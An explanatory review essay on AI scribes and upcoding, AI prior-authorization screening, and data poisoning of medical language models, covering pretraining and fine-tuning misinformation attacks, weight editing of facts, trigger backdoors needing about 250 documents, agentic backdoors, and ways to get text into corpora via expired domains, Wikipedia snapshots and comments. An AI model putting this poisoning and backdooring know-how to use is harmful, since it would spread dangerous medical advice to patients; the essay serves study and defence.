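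In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption. The adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (Medicare's measure of the size of a service) per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Part of the increase came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week, but they also billed slightly more per visit. Insurers didn't refuse their claims more often. The doctors chose whether to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also say they can't tell upcoding from accurate coding or extra services.

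Sellers of AI scribes advertise larger effects. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a report by Abridge, one of these companies, that doctors at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that affect risk scores. According to Caroline Pearson, who heads a health technology institute, investors, insurers and providers privately agreed it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Advisory Board, 2026).

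It is harder to establish whether the extra codes are justified. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that adopted scribes. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among unrelated doctors. I don't think fraud would require one, because if they all earn more from higher codes, they can drift toward them without coordinating.

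In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, looking at diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients. They used blood transfusions to check how ill the patients were.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, hospitals where its use grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
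| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals in the first group may have been missing real cases in 2022, since they used the code only half as often as the others. But catching up would explain a rise only to about 8%, and their rate reached 12.3%. The American Hospital Association replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that claims about AI tools ignore other causes, such as an ageing patient population. But ageing can hardly have tripled anaemia among new mothers in three years. Transfusions are an imperfect check, though, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron.

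One insurer compared charts with the clinical criteria for anaemia. At a hospital system where use of the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the criteria. If those cases were typical, the true rate was below 4.7%. Of the studies of hospitals and AI tools described here, only this audit can distinguish upcoding from more complete recording. However, it covered one extreme system, and the insurer had an interest in the result.

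The audit also doesn't show that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues point out that coding rose as hospitals were adopting AI tools, but they didn't compare hospitals with and without them. Their organisation nevertheless estimates that AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion to spending in three years (HFMA, 2026).

Even a chart audit can miss an unsupported diagnosis code if an AI scribe wrote the chart. An auditor who reads that a patient had numb feet will accept the code for nerve damage, whether or not anyone examined her feet. Dai and colleagues suggest randomly checking signed notes against recordings of the visits, but GAO warns that some tools don't keep recordings. A code for anaemia could be checked against a laboratory result instead.

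### Insurers' own algorithms

Insurers have responded by automating too. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began to reduce many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one. A doctor who handles a complicated case well but writes only three lines about it can now lose money. Doctors can avoid this loss by buying a scribe that writes fuller notes, so the insurer's defence against long notes gives honest doctors a reason to produce them. Milli and colleagues would count the scribe subscription as part of the social burden.

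Traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization, started a trial of AI screening in January 2026 called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers 13 services in six states. Private companies use AI to assess authorization requests, and a clinician must review every denial. Each company runs its own undisclosed algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

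The companies earn money from the spending they prevent. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that they are paid for requests they deny unless the denial is reversed on appeal. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost the full 10% could make up for it with about 11% more denials of similar value, provided they were not reversed on appeal.

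Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These figures don't show how many denials were wrong. Establishing that would take an independent review of the cases, just as a rise in anaemia codes has to be checked against the charts. The records also include a request that went unanswered for 83 days and doctors' accounts of patients in pain while they waited. The Hertel Report says Senate Democrats have invoked congressional review of the programme.

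An appeal has some force in WISeR because a reversed denial earns nothing. A language model can draft one in seconds from the patient's notes and the stated reason for denial. A practice that tracked which letters succeeded would learn what persuades the reviewers, just as it learned to put headache first.

### Altered records as training data

Developers often train medical models on billing records because the codes already exist for millions of patients. A code chosen to get one claim paid can therefore affect decisions about other patients.

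In the maternity data, hospitals where anaemia codes rose recorded one transfusion for every five anaemia codes in 2022 and about one for every ten in 2025. A model trained on the later records would learn that anaemia after birth is about half as likely to need a transfusion as it was in the 2022 records. A warning system using that model might then underestimate the risk to a severely anaemic mother, although nobody at the hospitals was trying to influence it.

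Leaving out a diagnosis can do similar damage. A paediatrician in Geist's study recorded asthma only after a child had been in intensive care, to protect children's chances of getting life insurance or joining the armed forces. A model trained on that doctor's records would learn that childhood asthma is always dangerous. Geist also cites a survey in which half of primary care doctors had replaced a diagnosis of major depression with another code for at least one patient in the previous two weeks.

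The deception can also harm the patients it was meant to help. Suppose head scans find a serious problem in 10% of patients with headaches and 2% of patients with dizziness, and an insurer's model approves scans for any symptom where that rate is at least 8%. Doctors start reporting dizziness as headache, until half of all headache requests are for dizzy patients. The rate for "headache" falls to 6%. When the insurer retrains its model on these records, the model rejects scans for both groups, including patients whose doctors told the truth.

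Upcoded or "adjusted" diagnoses may be harder to clean out of training data than deliberately poisoned records, though, like the opioid alert's possible effect on training data, they aren't data poisoning in the strict sense. A poisoner adds a limited number of false records, while these diagnoses come from thousands of doctors and look like all the others. Collecting more data doesn't help, because payment rules push everyone's codes in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out as random mistakes tend to in a large dataset.

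Nobody seems to have measured how much gamed codes change a trained medical model. Geist warned in 2003 that deception could distort research based on patients' charts, but he thought it probably wasn't common enough to undermine results at the time, and he couldn't measure its frequency from his interviews. The closest evidence is MedPAC's estimate. Medicare fits its payment formula to records from the traditional programme, and overpays when it applies the formula to the fuller records of Medicare Advantage. The estimate therefore measures the effect of coding differences between the training data and the cases a model is used on, rather than the effect of errors in the training data. Researchers could test for the latter by training one model on billed codes and another on the same patients' codes after a chart audit, then comparing their predictions for patients whose diagnoses a laboratory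 has confirmed.

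## Medical misinformation planted in a language model's training data

Someone who writes false medical articles for a language model to learn from is deliberately poisoning its training data, unlike a doctor who reports dizziness as headache. The effect is also easier to study, because researchers can train one model with the false articles and one without, then compare their answers.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of good answers. False text can get in at either stage. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on pretraining and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to give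 harmful answers.

### Exposed topics and false articles

The researchers used The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile's 22 parts by how strictly people check what goes into them, to see where an outsider could add false references. They classed 15 as stable, including court opinions and PubMed's medical literature. They classed the other seven as vulnerable, including YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages. PubMed supplied most of the medical references, but Common Crawl also supplied a significant share. Amplyfi, a software vendor, says 27.4% of the medical references came from the vulnerable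 parts.

The division is rough. Wikipedia counts as stable because its editors check one another's changes, though the researchers accept that a false edit made just before someone copies the site could end up in the copy. PubMed, another stable source, contains papers that recommend outdated treatments, so a model can learn bad advice from it that nobody planted.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the researchers got around this without a systematic method. The articles read like research papers and contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down a procedure's risks. The researchers generated 5,000 articles for each of ten topics in a field and kept the other topics as controls. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

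The training software drew a fixed share of the text from these false articles, which were never posted online, and the rest from The Pile. Each training step used 1,048,576 tokens, so about 5,200 tokens per step came from the articles at a share of 0.5%, and about 10,500 at 1%. One clean model and six poisoned ones were trained at these shares, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and on 31.4 billion tokens. The researchers later trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and tested much smaller shares using misinformation about vaccines.

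The smallest share was one million false tokens in roughly 100 billion:

1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.00001 = 0.001%

The articles averaged 600 tokens, so about 1,700 of them make up a million tokens. At a fifth of a cent each, they would cost less than $4. For Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same share (0.001%) is 20 million tokens. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that this would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

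### How much worse the answers became

To test a model, the researchers gave it a short opening, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Clinicians read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the topic could receive the false advice.

At poisoned shares of 0.5% and 1%, the models produced more misinformation on the attacked topics and more harmful text on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. For vaccines, a poisoned share of 0.01% led to wrong information in more than 10% of answers, and a share of 0.001% led to harmful content in more than 7%, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. Reducing the poisoned share tenfold therefore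 removed only about a third of the errors.

Small language models make many medical errors even without poisoned data, so the difference from a clean model is more informative than the total number of errors. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. Carew, summarising the study for doctors, gives a P value of 0.03836. If the false articles had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 26 experiments. The result is plausible but needs repeating, because it only narrowly passes the usual threshold of one in 20 and the study used only one training corpus.

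Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. They prompted one model to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that the models had never learned to follow instructions or use documents supplied with a question. The first two remedies were therefore unlikely to work. The increase in harmful answers at 0.001% poisoning was so close to the limit of detection that a remedy could have halved it without producing a significant result.

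### Poisoning during fine-tuning

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to pretrain one, so whoever supplies the fine-tuning examples or the finished model could plant misinformation. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes, paired with either ordinary or false answers. The false answers advised against a Covid-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin to the prescription (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The table shows how often the models made each recommendation for about 200 other patients after fine-tuning on ordinary answers and after fine-tuning on false ones.

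| Model | Vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

These models are far larger than Alber's and had been through their developers' safety training. Every example in the poisoned sets was also false, a far higher share than in Alber's. When the researchers mixed true and false examples, the effect grew with the share of false ones, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off once around three-quarters were false. A few bad records in a hospital's own fine-tuning data would therefore do much less than the table suggests. The attacker has to control most of the set, or fine-tune a model and persuade others to use it.

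In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues poisoned BioGPT, a small open model trained on biomedical text, including a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They used GPT-3.5 to write answers that included a chosen drug or procedure, then trained BioGPT on those answers. When asked what to give a breast cancer patient for diarrhoea, the poisoned model recommended mesna, which protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, instead of loperamide. It also invented a reason why mesna would help.

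This attacker only needs to get false examples into the fine-tuning data and doesn't need access to the model. Das and colleagues argue that publishing such material could be enough, but they didn't test this, because they put the examples into the training set themselves.

### Editing one fact in the weights

An attacker who has a copy of the model can plant misinformation without altering its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes how editing about 1.1% of a model's weights changed individual medical facts. Strictly, this is not data poisoning, but the user gets the same kind of false advice.

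The method treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. A subject such as insulin reaches the layer as a list of numbers called a key. The layer multiplies the key by a grid of weights to produce a second list, the value, which encodes what the model has learned about the subject. The attacker calculates the value that would make the model produce the false statement, then finds a new grid that turns the same key into that value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

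Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. Insulin's key is (1, 0) and aspirin's is (0, 1), and the grid returns each key unchanged. The value (1, 0) means "treats high blood sugar", (−1, 0) means "treats low blood sugar" and (0, 1) means "treats pain":

| | Grid of weights | Insulin's value | Aspirin's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | first row 1, 0; second row 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
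| After | first row −1, 0; second row 0, 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Changing one weight from 1 to −1 reverses the fact about insulin and leaves the one about aspirin unchanged. Keys in a real model have thousands of numbers and overlap, so the actual formula also accounts for how keys vary.

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false facts on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The false completion became much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the question. The error also spread to related text. After an edit, one model described nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. A drug company could use the method to make a model name its product as the only first-choice treatment for a disease.

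The attacker must have the weights, which rules out models that a company runs only on its own servers. The attacker must also get people to download the altered copy. Das and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model called GPT-J and published it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Han and colleagues suggest comparing a model's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its weights, with the hash of the original model. Changing even one weight changes the hash, but so does legitimate fine-tuning. A hospital can therefore use the comparison to check that it has the untouched original, but not to decide whether a version adapted for medicine has been tampered with.

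### Why exam scores barely change

Alber's poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on five standard medical tests, all made up of questions with fixed answers. One of them, MedQA, has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. If five of those questions concern a drug targeted by the misinformation, and a model that would normally get four of them right gets all five wrong, its score falls by 4 / 1,273, or 0.3 percentage points. The sampling error for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly is about 1.1 points, so a loss this small can't be distinguished from chance.

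A simpler explanation for Alber's own models is that they had little knowledge for the false articles to damage, since language models with 1.3 billion parameters generally do little better than guessing on licensing questions. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o are a better test, because they answered around 80% of MedQA correctly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* calls the differences between poisoned and clean versions negligible, but two of them look real. The version trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on the MedMCQA test, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The version trained to prescribe the dangerous drug combination scored 61.2% on another test, PubMedQA, against 67.7%. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error. But the version that ordered unnecessary scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart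 on all three tests. Even if the gaps are real, a hospital that buys a model has no clean counterpart to compare it with, and a score of 69.9% wouldn't look suspicious.

The attack on BioGPT left clearer traces. Das and colleagues write that standard measures barely distinguished its answers from clean ones, but in their own results one measure of word overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after poisoned fine-tuning and to 0.31 after weight editing. Exam results can also change a great deal if the attacker targets the exam, though an attacker who wants to sell one drug has no reason to do so. When Han and colleagues planted 1,048 false statements chosen to match licensing questions, 36% of the model's answers changed.

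A drop in a model's exam score can show that someone has retrained it, but not that the new material is false. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on a false claim about the spleen, and its score on a general exam of 14,042 questions fell by 8.0 points. Training on the true fact lowered the score almost as much, with a difference of 0.2 points between the two versions.

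Exam scores are poor grounds for approving a medical model if someone may have had a reason to tamper with it, because they measure average knowledge and a poisoner needs to corrupt only one topic. A regulator could add open-ended questions about the most lucrative or controversial topics, such as best-selling drugs and vaccines, and have clinicians read the answers.

Direct questions can also miss the effect. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then had a simple program pick a country's capital from eight cards using only the model's yes-or-no answers. In one experiment, a small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. Those same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Between two truthfully trained models, the choice changed this way in only about 3 games. The experiment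 didn't test medical facts, but a medical model could similarly name the right drug when asked about it and still give a wrong recommendation that depends on the same fact.

### Checking answers against a graph of medical facts

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of trying to find out what it learned. Their check uses BIOS, a knowledge graph (a database of medical concepts and the relations between them) drawn from the PubMed literature. The version they used has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, such as one linking aspirin to a condition it may treat.

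GPT-4 first breaks the answer into short statements of the same form. A second model finds the closest matching concepts and relation in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain the combination, the check treats the statement as false. The check reverses its verdict for negative statements. For example, the claim that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) matches the relation "may treat". The graph doesn't list that relation for the pair, so the check accepts the claim.

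The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, says the check runs in nearly real time on ordinary hardware. But it also wrongly flagged about 56% of harmless passages, which is easy to miss because most of the test passages were harmful. The check classified 78.1% of passages correctly overall, and the three reported rates are consistent only if about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. Of those 1,000, it would have caught 657 of the harmful passages and wrongly flagged 161 of the 285 harmless ones.

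In ordinary use, far fewer answers would be harmful. If 70 in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates held, the check would catch 64 of them and also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless answers. Only about one alert in nine would be correct, and doctors would probably stop reading them. The check might still be useful for choosing which answers software or a reviewer should examine again, if each review takes little time or money.

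A graph also can't reject a harmful answer made entirely of true relations. Checking an answer against the graph may confirm that paracetamol treats pain but not detect that the recommended dose is twice the safe maximum. A biased preference for one of two suitable drugs, as in Omar's experiment with advertisements, would also pass because both drugs appear in the graph. Replacing BIOS with another graph isn't easy. The researchers tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained only about 11% of the true relations they looked for and had no path from appendicitis to the operation that removes the appendix.

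### What could reach a commercial model

Alber and colleagues trained their own models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and placed the false text directly in the training data. They did not poison GPT-4 or Llama 2, as summaries of the study sometimes imply. For an attack on a commercial model to work, the developer would have to collect the false text and fail to filter it out, and the text's effect would have to survive later training.

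Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often text planted in web page comments gets past the first obstacle, the processing that turns pages into training data. They simulated the comments rather than posting them, and processed the pages with filters that developers of open models use. Of nearly 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that planted text would survive on about 0.13% of all pages, which is still more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one recent training corpus.

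Delivering Alber's dose is therefore possible, but it would cost much more than producing the false articles alone. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so a million tokens would require 20,000 comments in the final data. Since about 4% of posted comments survive (0.719 × 0.055), the attacker would need to post half a million. Software can do that, though websites may delete many first. Publishing whole articles on the attacker's own sites would take fewer pages, but Graf and colleagues didn't measure how many of those would survive. Poisoning a larger corpus might not take proportionally more documents, because backdoor experiments suggest that a roughly fixed number can be enough.

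Later training seems to remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between competing companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about as strong in large models as in small ones. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is the best reason to doubt that Alber's result carries over to commercial chatbots, which are much larger and go through far more later training. However, 709 million parameters is a long way to extrapolate from, and a brand preference may fade at a different rate from a false belief about a vaccine.

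Retraining a model to correct a false fact may not correct the decisions that depend on it. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the models named the capitals correctly again, but the decisions that depended on those facts did not recover. A developer who learns of a planted claim about a drug could therefore fix the chatbot's answers to direct questions about the claim and still leave some treatment recommendations wrong.

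The fine-tuning results apply more directly to commercial models, since the researchers obtained them on GPT-4o through Microsoft's commercial service. They concern a customised model trained on examples from an untrustworthy source, and don't show that an outsider can change the version everyone else uses. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, an outsider may be able to mislead it with false web pages without changing the model.

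## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Alber's team measured the vaccine misinformation in their experiment as a share of the training text, and the smallest dose was 0.001%. If an attack's success depends on that share, a developer can protect a model by training it on more text, because an attacker then has to plant more false documents. If a fixed number of false documents is enough, extra text gives no protection, and collecting it from more websites gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

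In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A model trained on less than a twentieth as much text needed about the same number. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the larger model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

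### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose the invented clinic's application form has a comment box. The clinic's logistic model gives each point of fitness a weight of 0.1 and has a constant of −6, so an applicant who scores 40 gets z = −2 and a 12% probability of approval. The model also has a weight, w, for an odd phrase in the comment box. No genuine applicant has used the phrase, so w is 0. A poisoner adds records of applicants who scored 40 and wrote the phrase, falsely marked as approved. If training on these records raises w to 4, a new applicant who scores 40 and writes the phrase gets z = 2 and an 88% probability of approval. The phrase is the trigger, and applicants who don't write it get the same results as before.

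For each record, a standard training algorithm changes a feature's weight by:

step size × (correct answer − predicted probability) × value of the feature

The correct answer is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the phrase's value is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. That value is always 0 in genuine records, so only poisoned records change w, whether there are ten thousand genuine records or ten million. With a step size of 0.05 and the other weights held fixed, w reaches 4 after about 225 poisoned records. Halving the step size doubles that number.

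A language model has no separate weight for each phrase, so training on ordinary text can gradually overwrite a backdoor. But the example suggests why the amount of clean text might matter so little. Text without the trigger doesn't correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

Ordinary testing misses backdoors because developers use typical questions, which almost never contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters, no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. Clinicians who read a model's open-ended answers about vaccines and best-selling drugs could find false beliefs like those in Alber's models, but this wouldn't reveal a backdoor either. A tester would have to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases, and phrases similar to the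 trigger mostly fail to set off the backdoor.

### The same 250 documents in small and large models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for training the best model with a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and training set size, with training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data for each combination and trained each version with three random seeds, which gave 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

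Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They gave each model 300 ordinary openings to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text it produced. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text noticeably breaks down.

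With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the successful dose was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

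To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, the researchers trained an existing model further to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

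These experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while Llama 2, already an old model, was trained on nearly eight times as much text. Nothing in the trend suggests that the number of documents needed would suddenly start to rise, but nobody has published a test at the scale of the largest commercial models.

### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. For all three sets, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German after the trigger in more than 80% of tests. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest. The success of a second backdoor, which made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, also depended mainly on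 the number of poisoned examples.

The required number is not perfectly constant. For the German backdoor, the researchers fitted this formula, in which n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^b)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% shows that b rises by only about a sixth when n grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula is too rough to predict the actual counts, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, mattered much more. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

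Clean data can also make a fine-tuning attack stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to train models to answer in German when a prompt contained a particular signal. Gemma 3 4B did so in 92% of tests after training on 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones, though this was a single run. Without clean data, the model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. Qwen3 8B never got above 4% with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. With few poisoned examples, however, too much clean data weakened the effect. The assumption that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore a useful approximation for some mixtures of poisoned and clean data but badly wrong for others.

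### What survives later training

Souly's models had not been through the later training that turns a language model into a commercial chatbot. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

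Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. After training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples to counter it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

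Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor survives clean training, using a harder behaviour. They wanted an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by giving commands to a computer, to issue a harmful command whenever it saw the trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 500,000 short documents, and then put the models through three stages of clean training. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters.

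The backdoor survived, but its strength depended very much on the trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that could already appear in the victim's own files, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, success within 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. General test scores again did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

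With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. The comparison with Souly's result isn't quite fair, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, and it would take about 2,100 of them to match Souly's 420,000 tokens. But even with 2,500 documents, the success rate within 32 attempts was at most 1.7% after all three stages of clean training.

Larger doses gave erratic results. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, but they can't establish how many this attack needs or whether that number is fixed.

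### Getting text into a training corpus

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways for outsiders to change public training data. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the files. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different material there for later developers to download. The other method uses Wikipedia, which developers copy from periodic snapshots. Someone who adds a false statement to a page just before a snapshot may get it into the copy, even if other editors soon remove it from the live page.

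Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus of three trillion tokens. That is about 8 billion tokens, or 19,000 times the number of poisoned tokens that worked on Souly's largest model. A very small fraction of those edits could be enough if the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same for a corpus of that size.

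Web crawls now supply most of the documents in such collections. In Dolma 3, a newer version, they account for 97%, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections. In their simulation, planted text would survive on about 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker picking pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Most of those pages would have no comment section. An attacker who visited only pages with one would need about 6,300 comments.

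However, those comments average about 50 tokens. Souly's experiments varied the number of poisoned documents but not their typical length, so they don't show whether 250 short comments would work as well as 250 long documents. If the total amount of text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to reach 420,000 tokens, and would have to post more than 200,000 comments to get that many.

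A drug company can't poison a model just by buying advertisements on web pages. Graf and colleagues found that the content of automatically placed advertisements loads separately and doesn't appear in the text collected for training.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests, rewriting removed the harmful signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Souly's main experiment used a gibberish attack, so its documents are among the easier ones to neutralise. A plausible article about a false treatment is more likely to survive rewriting.

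### False beliefs that need no trigger

A saboteur who wants a medical chatbot to fail can make it produce gibberish, but a company selling a drug needs it to make a believable recommendation. The company would also prefer that the recommendation reach every patient with the relevant disease, whether or not their question contains a trigger. Souly's result doesn't establish that a fixed number of documents can achieve this.

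Experiments by Graf and colleagues on preferences between companies offer some evidence. The researchers trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can compare a small and a larger model that received nearly the same amount of planted text. The last column shows how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did, before any fine-tuning.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share of training text | Increase in preference |
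|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both pairs, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects even though the text's share of the training data differed tenfold. This suggests that the amount can matter more than the share even without a trigger. But the comparison used only three pairs of companies, and later fine-tuning removed most of the effect from the larger model.

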